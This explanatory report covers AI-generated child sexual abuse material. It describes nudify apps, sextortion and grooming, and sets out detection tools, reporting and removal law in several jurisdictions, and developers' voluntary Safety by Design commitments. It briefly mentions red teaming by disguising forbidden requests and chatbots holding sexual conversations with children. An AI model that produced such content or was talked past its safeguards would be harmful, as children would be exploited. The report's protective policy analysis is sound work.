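# What frontier AI developers owe children: preventing sexual-abuse misuse and disclosing how it is measured and reduced

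## What counts as child-safety misuse, and who deals with it?

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio and video, and some people use them to sexually exploit children. These people make abuse imagery, alter photographs of real children, and use fabricated pictures or invented identities to groom and blackmail children. Legislators, prosecutors and researchers have asked the companies that develop the models to prevent this and to disclose how they measure and reduce it. These companies are mainly frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

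Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is any image, video or other material that shows the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a child. Possessing it is a crime in most countries. CSAM is AI-generated if someone made or altered it with a generative model, whether or not it depicts a real child. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, note that some authors reserve "AI-generated" for wholly synthetic pictures and call an edited photograph "AI-manipulated". This distinction is blurry because a wholly synthetic picture can resemble an identifiable child or come from a model trained on data that included photographs of real abuse.

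The term mainly covers realistic material rather than drawings. UK law puts cartoons, drawings and other non-photographic images in a separate "prohibited" class. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds CSAM and has it removed, placed only 82 AI-generated items in that class in 2025. It assessed 8,029 others as realistic enough to fall under the same laws as photographs, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

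### The main forms of misuse

An offender may generate new imagery from a written description alone, or use a "nudify" app to turn an ordinary photograph of a real, clothed child into a nude or sexual image. The offenders are often children themselves. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and 11 boys were involved in making or sharing the pictures. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the child-protection nonprofit Thorn in which 1 in 17 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 say they have been victims of deepfake nudes.

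Some offenders make new images of known victims, children whose abuse was photographed years ago and whose pictures still circulate. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* describes photorealistic videos of these children in new scenarios, many of them worse than those in the original images.

Sextortion is blackmail with sexual images. The offender threatens to publish them unless the child sends money or more images, or submits to a sexual act. With generative AI, the offender no longer has to obtain such an image first. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude image and the offender made one and used that instead. Estimates of how common this is vary. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an analysis of financial sextortion reports in which 11% of those with identifiable tactics involved fabricated imagery.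 Kale and colleagues cite a survey in which 13% of US victims said the offender had used AI, and an Australian survey in which 41% of young victims said the material had been digitally manipulated. Digital manipulation includes methods other than AI, which may explain some of the gap.

Grooming is gradually winning a child's trust for sexual ends. In US reporting, it falls under "online enticement", which means communicating online with someone believed to be a child, with intent to commit a sexual offence or abduction. An offender may use AI to create a fake account rather than abuse images.

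Such misuse differs from the harm that a chatbot does to a child who is using it, for instance by holding a sexual conversation with a 13-year-old. In misuse, the offender is the user, and the child may never have touched the product. The remedies also differ, since checking users' ages may protect a child from a chatbot but does nothing about an adult who wants abuse images. Many official letters and laws address both problems, so a duty or statistic labelled "child safety" can concern either one. Some cases are borderline. IWF analysts have found chatbot services that invite users to act out the abuse of a fictional child and that carry AI-generated abuse images. These count as misuse because no child takes part in the conversation.

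### Why synthetic material harms real children

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page reports more than 275 identified direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025 alone. In many of those cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them, so the child faced danger beyond the image itself. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives the same figure for the period since 2023, so the exact window is unclear. Either way, the figure is a minimum because it counts only children who have been identified.

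Generative AI adds to the harm that survivors of earlier abuse already live with. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and IWF analysts have found freely downloadable models that offenders trained on those images. The report also cites a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, in which nearly 70% of survivors whose abuse had been recorded lived in constant fear of being recognised by someone who had seen the images. For 30%, this had already happened. The survey predates generative AI and concerned photographs, but it seems fair to apply its findings to AI-generated images, since survivors fear being recognised and a convincing fake is just as recognisable.

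*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as criminal in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the roughly 4,500 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts had recorded age and sex. Most of the children appeared to be between seven and 13, though the IWF also found images of children under two. The image counts are not comparable with the 2025 total of 8,029 items, which also included 3,443 videos, up from 13 in 2024.

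Any such count depends partly on where analysts look. IWF analysts label an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates that it is. As fakes become more realistic, more of them will pass as photographs.

Children have also been reporting fakes of themselves. Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, lets under-18s in the UK ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. It received 420 reports involving suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, against 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed criminal imagery in 268 of the 420. The child decides whether to call an image "faked", and the term includes ordinary photo editing, so the share that involved AI is unknown. These numbers are small compared with the estimate from a study by UNICEF,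 ECPAT and INTERPOL that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. Most such children presumably never contact a hotline.

Synthetic images also hinder police work. Investigators search abuse imagery for clues to children who are in danger now, and every synthetic image takes up their time. They may look for a child who does not exist, or dismiss a real child as fake. Defendants can also claim that genuine evidence was computer-generated, although the IWF considers that argument limited in practice so far.

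Some AI-generated CSAM harms identifiable people, including Olivia and the children in NCMEC's count, whether or not viewing it leads to further abuse. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject the claim that wholly synthetic material has no victim and might even divert offenders from abusing children. They argue that it may draw in people who would otherwise have held back, because it seems safe or legal to them, and may dull the inhibitions of those who already use it. The evidence for these effects is thinner than the evidence of direct harm. The IWF relies partly on a Finnish survey of 5,171 people who had viewed CSAM, of whom 44% said that viewing it had made them think about seeking contact with children and 37% said they had sought it. The respondents were anonymous dark-web users answering questions about CSAM in general, and a survey of this kind cannot establish that the viewing caused the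 behaviour.

### Who does what, and who may hold the material

Responsibility begins with the developer, who trains the model. A deployer offers the model to users, and may be the same company or another, such as an app maker that pays for access. Hosting platforms are websites where people share models they have built or modified. They matter because anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Once a copy is on a private computer, the developer no longer sees what its user does with it. Most AI-generated abuse material now comes from open-source models, according to Kale and colleagues. This complicates the question of what frontier developers owe children, since several of them keep their best models on their own servers.

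NCMEC acts as the clearinghouse for the United States and, because so many large platforms are American, for much of the world. Since 1998 its CyberTipline has taken reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from companies and the public. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Of these, 1.5 million were connected to generative AI, but most of those came from one company and contained no information police could act on. A CyberTipline report is actionable if it has enough detail about the offender, the victim or the source for police to act on. NCMEC sends reports to police forces in the US and abroad, who investigate, identify victims and make arrests.

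The IWF does similar work from Britain and is one of the few hotlines in the world allowed to search for CSAM instead of waiting for reports. It also campaigns, and its head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, responded to the 2026 figures by demanding tools "which cannot be abused this way", as quoted in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

Two other organisations, Thorn and the Tech Coalition, come up often. Thorn builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a group that works on responsible technology, published the Safety by Design principles, a set of child-safety commitments for generative AI. Polgar (2024), in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that committed to them. Rebecca Portnoff, a co-author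 of both research papers cited above, works at Thorn, so the research and the commitments come partly from the same people. Companies use the Tech Coalition, a cross-industry body, to share data on how offenders behave across their platforms.

What each of these parties can do depends heavily on whether it may lawfully touch the material. Kale and colleagues set out the position from a mainly American perspective:

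| | General public | Developers and providers | Hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Use lists of CSAM fingerprints | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

The exceptions are limited. In certain cases, a company may extract numerical representations from CSAM it has detected on its own platform and use them to train a detection tool. For direct access it needs a partnership with a hotline or the police, so the engineers who know a model best work without seeing the material they are trying to keep it from producing. The scheme does not list Thorn or the Tech Coalition separately, and it gives nonprofits no special rights just for working on child protection. The police have the widest powers, but they may lack the money or technical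 expertise to examine AI models, as Kale and colleagues point out.

### The basic tools

Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with the hashes of confirmed CSAM. If analysts confirmed a photograph in 2019 and somebody uploads a copy today, the system recognises it without anyone looking at it again. NCMEC's analysts review an item at least three times before they add its hash to the list for companies. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Hash matching misses newly generated images because their hashes aren't on any list.

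For new material, companies use a classifier, a model that estimates how likely an unknown file or text is to be abusive. It might score an uploaded picture 0.93, and the company might send everything above 0.8 to a human reviewer.

Precision and recall describe how well a classifier works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are abusive. If a classifier flags 80 items and 60 of them are abusive, its precision is 75%. Recall is the share of all abusive items that the classifier flags. If there were 100 abusive items in total, its recall is 60%. A company can calculate precision by reviewing the flagged items. Recall is harder to calculate because it requires knowing the total number of abusive items.

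Developers also try to find weaknesses before offenders do through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, for example by disguising a forbidden request as a harmless one. Since US law forbids producing CSAM even as a test, some developers test with a lawful stand-in, called a proxy concept. They also need to check for concept fusion, a model's ability to combine things it has only seen separately. For example, a model that has seen blond people and people in glasses, but never both together, can draw a blond person in glasses. Similarly, removing every abuse image from the training data may not prevent misuse if the model has learned from both adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children.

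The public usually learns about any of this from a model card or system card, the developer's own document on a model's training, tests, limits and safeguards. In it, the developer might state that it ran hash matching over its training images and removed adult content. Kale and colleagues observe that developers typically describe their safety mechanisms publicly only at a high level.

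## What does the law require of AI developers?

Legislators wrote most child-protection law for people who trade in abuse images and for companies whose services carry those images. An AI developer is not obviously either. Its legal duties usually depend on whether it also runs the service through which people use its model. OpenAI trains its models and operates ChatGPT, so it has duties both as a developer and as a service provider. A company that only publishes an open-weight model has far fewer duties.

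The table roughly summarizes the law in the United States, the European Union, the UK and Australia. A "host" here is a site where users post files or share models.

| Duty | Developer | Deployer | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to make or hold CSAM | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To report CSAM it knows about (US) | Only if it runs a service | Yes | Yes |
| To remove CSAM | Only if users can post content on its service | Only if users can post content on its service | Yes |
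| To prevent a model from producing CSAM | In the EU and Australia, mainly for finished products | In the EU and Australia | Partly, in Australia |
| To publish the results of child-safety tests | No | No | No |

### Making and holding the material

The ban on making or possessing CSAM applies to AI companies and their staff as it does to anyone else. US federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real minor in sexually explicit conduct, and pictures altered to show an identifiable minor in such conduct. A developer possesses CSAM if its training data contains abuse images. Possession is a crime only if the holder knows about the images, so the legal risk begins when someone at the company finds and keeps them. The ban also limits how developers can test their models.

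A 2011 directive requires EU countries to criminalise realistic images of child sexual abuse. Negotiators agreed on an update in June 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026), the update creates new technological offences and gives prosecutors more time to bring cases. Digital Journal's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026) reports that paying to watch live-streamed abuse will also become an offence. Directives bind governments, so the update will affect developers only once national parliaments have changed their criminal codes.

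Making an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child has long been a crime in the UK. In its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, the government drafted a further offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a child sexual abuse "image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers only tools made or adapted for creating abuse images. As drafted, the offence applies to a person who retrains an open-weight model on photographs of abuse, even if that person never generates an image. It doesn't apply to the developer of the original general-purpose model, even if the developer could foresee the retraining.

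### Reporting

The main US reporting duty is in 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, under which companies send CyberTipline reports to NCMEC. It binds "providers", meaning companies that offer electronic communication services, or that offer remote storage and computing to the public. Congress took part of this definition from older surveillance law, as CustomsMobile's *§ 2258E. Definitions* shows, and did not have chatbots in mind. A company that runs a chatbot or image generator on its own servers seems to fit the definition, and AI companies do file reports. A developer that only publishes model weights does not seem to fit, and would have little to report.

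A provider that has "actual knowledge" of facts pointing to an offence must report them "as soon as reasonably possible", according to the statute's text in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*. The offences include those involving CSAM. Congress passed the REPORT Act in 2024, which added child sex trafficking and the enticement of children, so the duty now covers much of what people call grooming.

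A provider that learns only that someone is planning or about to commit an offence may report it but does not have to. The official code text in govinfo's *§ 2258A. Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) uses "may" for these reports and "shall" for mandatory ones. The distinction matters for generative AI because models refuse many abusive requests. If an image generator refuses a user's request for CSAM, the statute does not clearly settle whether the company must report the user. The company could argue that it knows only of an intention, since no image exists. But attempting to produce CSAM is itself a crime, so a cautious company would report the user anyway.

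Companies do not have to monitor, scan or search their users' content for child sexual abuse material, according to *Title 18, §2258A*, a plain-language summary of the statute. There is a constitutional reason for leaving the choice to them. If the government forced companies to search, courts might treat them as its agents, and defendants could try to have the evidence thrown out because nobody had a warrant. This has a slightly perverse result, since a company that runs hash matching on every upload may find thousands of files it must report, while a competitor can legally choose not to look.

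The statute also largely lets companies decide what a report contains. Congress made this explicit in 2018, with wording quoted in CustomsMobile's notes on the amendments: a report may include details of the case "at the sole discretion of the provider". A useful report on an AI-generated image would identify the account, include the file and the prompt, and state that the image is synthetic. A company can leave all of that out and still comply, so the many AI-related reports that gave police nothing to act on in 2025 may not have broken any rule.

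After reporting, the provider must preserve the reported material for one year so that investigators have time to request it. The REPORT Act extended this period from 90 days. The provider must store the files securely and restrict access to them, and it may keep them for longer. If it knowingly fails to report, it faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence if the service has at least 100 million monthly users, or up to $600,000 if the service is smaller. For repeat offences, the maximums are $1 million and $850,000. Frontier developers can easily afford these fines, which apply only to failures to report what a company already knew about.

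### Removing

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated images, which it calls "digital forgeries". The maximum sentence is three years if the victim is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, the act has also given victims a way to get these images taken down. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal requirements.

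The removal duty falls on hosts, mainly services that give the public a forum for user-generated content, such as social networks. An image generator that returns a picture only to the person who asked for it hardly fits that description, though one with a public gallery might. Removing a picture also leaves the model able to generate another.

In the EU, a host is not liable for users' illegal content as long as it does not know about the content and acts quickly once it does. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 goes further by requiring search engines and services on which users share content to assess the risk of CSAM and take steps against it, as well as remove what they find. When Parliament passed the Act, a chatbot that only answered its own user could fall outside both categories. Ministers promised in February 2026 to close that gap.

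### Preventing

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to add two bans aimed directly at what AI products can generate. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

One ban covers "nudification" in a broad sense, meaning systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, regardless of consent and whether or not the child is identifiable or real. The Regulation uses the 2011 directive's definition of CSAM, which covers visual material and live performances. Written stories about abuse therefore seem to fall outside the ban, even when a chatbot produces them on request.

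In the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. This may be the model's developer or an app maker that built on someone else's model. A "deployer" is an organisation or professional that uses the system, though elsewhere the word usually means whoever offers a model to users.

A provider breaks the CSAM ban if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. That is the easy case. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), a guide from an international network of 58 hotlines, also sets out a second situation, which matters more to frontier developers because it can apply to a general-purpose product. A provider also breaks the ban if all of the following are true:

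- Producing CSAM is a reasonably foreseeable outcome of how the system works.
- Users can reproduce that outcome without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

A one-off output would probably not be enough, since the outcome has to be reproducible. But if users could repeatedly get abuse images out of an ordinary image generator by rewording their requests, the provider would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the Regulation, give examples such as cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abusive accounts.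 This standard is sensible, but it changes with the state of the art, and a company can hardly demonstrate that its safeguards work without measuring them.

The ban is harder to apply to open-weight models. Someone who retrains one to make CSAM and offers the result to others has built a system with a banned purpose. The original developer has a good defence if users could get CSAM only through significant modification. But the Regulation does not define "significant", and the definition will matter a great deal if users can easily switch off a downloaded model's safeguards. The ban also applies to AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from the models inside them, so a developer that publishes only weights could argue that it has not put a system on the market. The recitals suggest otherwise, since they refer to open-source releases when discussing which corrective measures are reasonable.

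Under the Act, a deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of creating the prohibited material. Accidental generation does not violate it. Private individuals are not deployers under the Act, so the typical offender at home is still subject to criminal law rather than this ban.

The AI Act's maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is far higher than the fines in § 2258A. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers outside the EU if people use their system's output inside it. When the same company makes both the model and the product, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the product, with some exceptions. Most frontier developers make both, so they will deal mainly with one regulator in Brussels instead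 of 27 national ones.

Australia imposed prevention duties earlier, through an industry standard that has bound companies since December 2024. Generative AI services that pose a material risk of producing CSAM must assess the risk, build in safeguards, and keep testing and improving their models. Sites that distribute models must prohibit this misuse in their terms and act when users break them, so the standard covers hosts of open-weight models, which the EU ban does not clearly do. A separate code covers search engines, including their AI features. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Australia's newer codes on companion chatbots mostly address a different problem, which is what children see when they use a product.

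### Searching private messages in Europe

EU privacy law normally stops email and messaging services from inspecting what their users send. From 2021, a temporary exemption let them voluntarily scan for CSAM and grooming. The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, failed to agree on a two-year extension in time. A company that kept scanning private messages in the EU then risked breaking confidentiality rules, even though US law required American companies to report anything they found.

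The EU revived the exemption in July, after a gap of more than three months. The Council accepted a version that Parliament had amended, and the new rule runs until 3 April 2028, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt from scanning. The European Union's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) also excludes audio. If a service detects grooming, or an image not previously identified as CSAM, a person has to confirm the finding before the company reports it.

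Talks on a permanent law have continued since the Commission proposed one in May 2022. Parliament wants companies to scan only specific targets, and only with a judge's permission. The Commission and the Council disagree, and Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that they have discussed going around Parliament's negotiating team. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), negotiators have provisionally left encrypted content out but have not settled whether companies may scan for new material and grooming as well as known images. A law that limited scanning to known images would miss almost all newly generated AI CSAM. The next round of talks is due on 8 December 2026.

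The detection rule matters less to AI developers than the publicity around it suggests, because it covers messages between people. A conversation with a chatbot seems to fall outside it, so a developer that checks prompts and outputs has to comply with general data protection law instead. Google and Meta also run messaging or email services, so they have to comply with both sets of rules.

### Disclosing

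The same EU detection rule also requires unusually precise disclosure. Every company that relies on the exemption must publish a report within six months of the exemption taking effect and then each January. The reports must include the number of cases found, the measures taken to limit errors, and the number and rate of false positives for each technology. Outsiders can use these figures to roughly estimate a tool's precision, but not its recall. Even so, the law requires more disclosure from a company that scans email than from one that releases an image generator.

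The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the models, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate the models, reduce these risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

It is debatable whether CSAM counts as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act. The definition includes harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale, which describes CSAM well. But the risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can produce abuse images. An EU code of practice gives developers one way to show compliance, but the Act does not require them to publish any child-safety test results.

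EU law also requires AI-generated or altered content to carry machine-readable marks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), this rule has applied since 2 August 2026, though providers whose systems were already on the market had another four months to comply. The marks could spare investigators a search for a child who does not exist, but only if the offender used a compliant product and left the mark in place.

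Several US states have passed disclosure laws for frontier developers, but they address other dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. It focuses on "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. AI-generated CSAM does not meet this test because, although it can harm thousands of children, it harms them one at a time and in ways the definition does not cover.

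New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027 and follow a similar approach. The Illinois law adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor who checks a company against a framework for catastrophic risk would have little reason to review its child-safety files unless the company had chosen to include the subject. These states have created much of the system that child-safety disclosure would need, but they apply it to catastrophic risk.

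### Criminal liability for what users generate

The duties so far apply to a company's own conduct. It is harder to say whether someone at the company can be guilty of a crime because a user made CSAM with its model. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger et al., 2026) examines this question under German law. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars assessed scenarios that computer scientists had written. The prosecutors and scholars worked separately at first, then resolved their disagreements in discussion.

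In the basic scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and deliberately makes realistic CSAM with it. The user is the main offender, but the person legally responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting. This would be an individual, such as a researcher or a company's legal representative, because only natural persons can commit crimes under German law. A prosecutor has to prove intent rather than mere carelessness. "Conditional" intent is enough, which roughly means that the person saw the crime as a real possibility and accepted it.

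Most of the analysis concerns what might prove that state of mind. The clearest evidence is a model's purpose. If someone built a model to make CSAM, the intention to help is obvious. A stated purpose that includes nudity can support a case when other circumstances also suggest misuse. A general-purpose model doesn't give prosecutors this evidence, but it doesn't protect the provider either.

Knowledge matters most once a company runs the model as a service. A company that unknowingly stores users' abuse images is not criminally liable for storing them, but when it finds out, it must block or remove them without delay. If it knows users are sharing CSAM through its service and lets them continue, the person responsible may be guilty of aiding distribution. If the company sells user data it knows contains CSAM, the person responsible could become a main offender. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues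 nevertheless advise providers to host their models instead of releasing them for download. A provider that hosts its model learns more about how it is used, and so has more duties, but it can also fix the model or shut it down.

Safeguards are a developer's best defence against a charge of aiding and abetting. The charge is unlikely if state-of-the-art moderation reduces the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates, but weak or missing moderation may suggest that the provider accepted the risk. The safeguards must be up to date when a user downloads the model, which may be years after publication, or, for a hosted model, each time a user makes a request. If a third party has modified the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever changed it last, though the original developer could still be liable.

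Mojica-Hanke and colleagues seem to go too far in arguing that terms of use that forbid CSAM offer the provider no protection and may even count against it. They reason that such terms show the provider foresaw the risk and accepted it. The terms do show foresight, but forbidding a use does not amount to accepting the risk of it. Almost every serious developer has such a clause, and it would be odd if leaving it out were the safer course. The argument works better against a provider that wrote the ban and then did nothing to enforce it.

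Moving abroad may not protect a provider, since German prosecutors can pursue CSAM offences even when they happen entirely outside Germany and involve no Germans. But other countries define complicity differently, so these conclusions do not carry over to the United States or the UK. The analysis also predates the EU's new ban, and one of its criticisms was that no law explicitly required generative AI providers to prevent CSAM. The AI Act now comes close to requiring this, and a German prosecutor could cite a breach of the ban as evidence that a provider had accepted the risk.

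Nobody has yet tested the theory in court. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending German case against a provider of generative AI, and they accept that other experts might read the law differently. In a partial precedent from 1998, a Munich court gave the head of the German subsidiary of CompuServe, an internet provider, a two-year suspended sentence because customers had used the service to reach CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year, but no law clarified German internet providers' position until 2007.

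## What have developers promised voluntarily?

The law leaves AI developers a lot of freedom over how they test their models and what they publish about it. Developers have made voluntary promises about some of this. The most detailed are the Safety by Design principles, which eleven companies have adopted. Most of them have reported publicly on the principles at least once, but no outsider has verified what they reported.

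### Promises from before generative AI

In March 2020, ministers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States published the Voluntary Principles to Counter Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse after consulting six companies, including Facebook, Google and Microsoft. The eleven principles cover services where people post, search and message each other. Companies "seek to" keep known child sexual abuse material off their services, find new material, stop grooming and livestreamed abuse, and keep search results from leading people to such material or activity. They also seek to regularly publish or share useful data on these efforts.

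Companies made these promises to governments and the public, but the governments appointed nobody to check that the companies kept them. It would also be hard to prove that a company had failed to "seek to" do something. The principles date from 2020, when few people had heard of image generators, and they don't cover training data or model testing.

The Tech Coalition, an industry body, published a voluntary framework for transparency reports in 2022. It suggests that companies describe their policies, their processes for finding abuse, and the results. Each company chooses which figures to report, so two companies can both follow the framework and publish figures that aren't comparable.

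Through Lantern, which the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, companies share signals about accounts that have broken their child-safety rules, such as a username, an email address or a hash. Suppose a social network bans a man for grooming and shares his email address. A chatbot company that finds the same address among its own users can then investigate the account and decide whether to act. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's first annual report on the principles of that name, records that OpenAI has joined Lantern and that Meta has begun sharing signals about nudify apps. Members owe this cooperation to one another, and the public can't see which signals a company received and ignored.

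The Tech Coalition offers a model of good practice for generative AI that reflects what "some" of its members do, along with a five-question risk check for companies to complete themselves. The questions include whether a company does red teaming for child-safety misuse and whether it publishes transparency or safety reports. The Coalition tells companies that answer no that they are "not alone". These materials may help a small firm that is just starting, but they are not binding on any company.

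### The Safety by Design principles

Ten companies agreed to the principles in April 2024, according to Thorn (2024): Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke joined in July. Civitai runs a site where people share models, Invoke provides image-generation software, and Metaphysic makes AI video for film studios. The list does not include xAI, which makes Grok, or the Chinese companies behind the best open-weight models. Offenders mostly use open-source models, so the absence of those Chinese companies is a significant gap.

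Thorn and All Tech Is Human wrote the nine principles with some of the companies that later signed them. The principles are arranged by stage of a model's life cycle.

| Stage | What the companies committed to |
|---|---|
| Develop | Keep CSAM and other exploitative material out of training data, report confirmed CSAM, and address the risk of training image, video and audio generators on both children and adult sexual content |
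| Develop | Stress-test models throughout development for their ability to produce abusive material, within the law, and use the results to make them safer |
| Develop | Build ways to tell whether an image or video is AI-generated, with offenders' attempts to defeat them in mind |
| Deploy | Combat abusive content and conduct in their products, and give users a way to report it |
| Deploy | Assess their own models before hosting them, add safeguards, and minimise the hosting of other people's models that generate CSAM |
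| Deploy | Try to provide information about their models, including a child-safety section, and support other developers' efforts |
| Maintain | Remove from their platforms and search results any models built to make CSAM and any services used to "nudify" children |
| Maintain | Invest in research, find out how offenders misuse their products, and keep safeguards effective |
| Maintain | Detect and remove CSAM on their platforms, and combat fraudulent uses of generative AI to sexually harm children |

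In some ways these promises go further than the law. They cover grooming messages, sextortion text and writing that promotes sexual interest in children, whereas the EU's new ban seems to leave out written material. The first principle also addresses concept fusion, so a company that trains an image generator has to do more than remove abuse images from its training data.

Other commitments are weaker than they appear. Companies promise to deploy solutions for marking AI-generated images, "such as considering" watermarks, as far as this is technically feasible. They will "endeavor" to provide a child-safety section. A separate paper sets out specific measures for implementing each principle, but a company could sign up to the principles without committing to the measures. Portnoff and Simpson do not list which companies committed to both.

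Some signatories added their own qualifiers. Meta said it would apply the principles "as appropriate". It also added a note that the promise to remove harmful models and services applies only to search engines and companies that offer other people's models to the public.

OpenAI (2024) published a shortened, eight-item version of the principles. It omits responsible hosting and the promise to address the mixing of depictions of children with adult sexual content in training data. It replaces the principle on identifying AI-generated media with a line about deploying "solutions to address adversarial misuse". OpenAI also promises to remove newly generated CSAM from its platform, whereas the original principle is about removing the models and services that produce it. OpenAI says on the same page that it has committed to the principles and links to Thorn's text, so it may have meant only to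 summarise them. Taken alone, though, its list commits the company to less than the original does.

The companies also agreed to publish their progress. OpenAI said it would release updates every year, while Meta promised updates without saying how often. Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic, which are among the smallest signatories, reported quarterly. Thorn (2025) summarises their reports from July 2024, October 2024 and January 2025, which are candid in places. For example, in October 2024 both Civitai and Metaphysic said they had made no progress since July because of other work priorities. The larger developers didn't have to give this kind of public account until the annual report.

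### What the companies reported after a year

Thorn's annual report, published in October 2025, covers April 2024 to April 2025. Companies could answer a survey, sometimes with a follow-up interview, or link to transparency reports they had already published. All eleven responded in some form. Civitai, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Mistral and OpenAI answered the survey, Anthropic and Google answered it and provided links, and Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI provided only links. For those last three, readers have to use documents written for other purposes to work out whether the company kept each promise.

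Companies that answered the survey could also choose whether Thorn would analyse the gap between what they had done and what they had promised. Portnoff and Simpson list unfinished work only for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral, and not for Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. Because the analysis was optional, readers can't tell from the missing lists whether the larger companies had gaps, but someone who skims the report could easily conclude that the smaller companies were behind.

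#### Training data

A year after signing, Anthropic said it was still "actively working to set up" hash matching for its training data and had begun applying a general filter for sexual content to images collected from the web. It released no models that could generate images, video or audio in this period, so the delay was less dangerous than it would have been at an image-generation company.

Google said it used hash matching and classifiers, and that in 2025 it found "a number of instances" of CSAM while preparing training datasets. It reported them to NCMEC before training any model on the data. Google didn't give the number, but its disclosure confirms that abuse images turn up in a frontier developer's data and that filtering can catch some of them.

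Meta filters its datasets unless people have reviewed them in full or they come from a platform with standard protections against CSAM. Meta considers whether the platform's terms forbid CSAM and whether the platform publicly says that it looks for and removes such material. Meta therefore relies partly on other companies' descriptions of themselves. OpenAI said only that it "takes steps" to remove CSAM and other harmful content.

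Mistral reported that it had audited 100% of its datasets. A footnote explains that this figure refers to its filter for nudity and other adult content, which is not the same as checking for CSAM. A filter built for ordinary pornography may miss abuse images, which often have low production values because the people who make them try to hide where they were. It may also miss exploitative pictures of children that contain no nudity. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a shorter summary of the year, makes this its first lesson and recommends tools designed specifically for CSAM.

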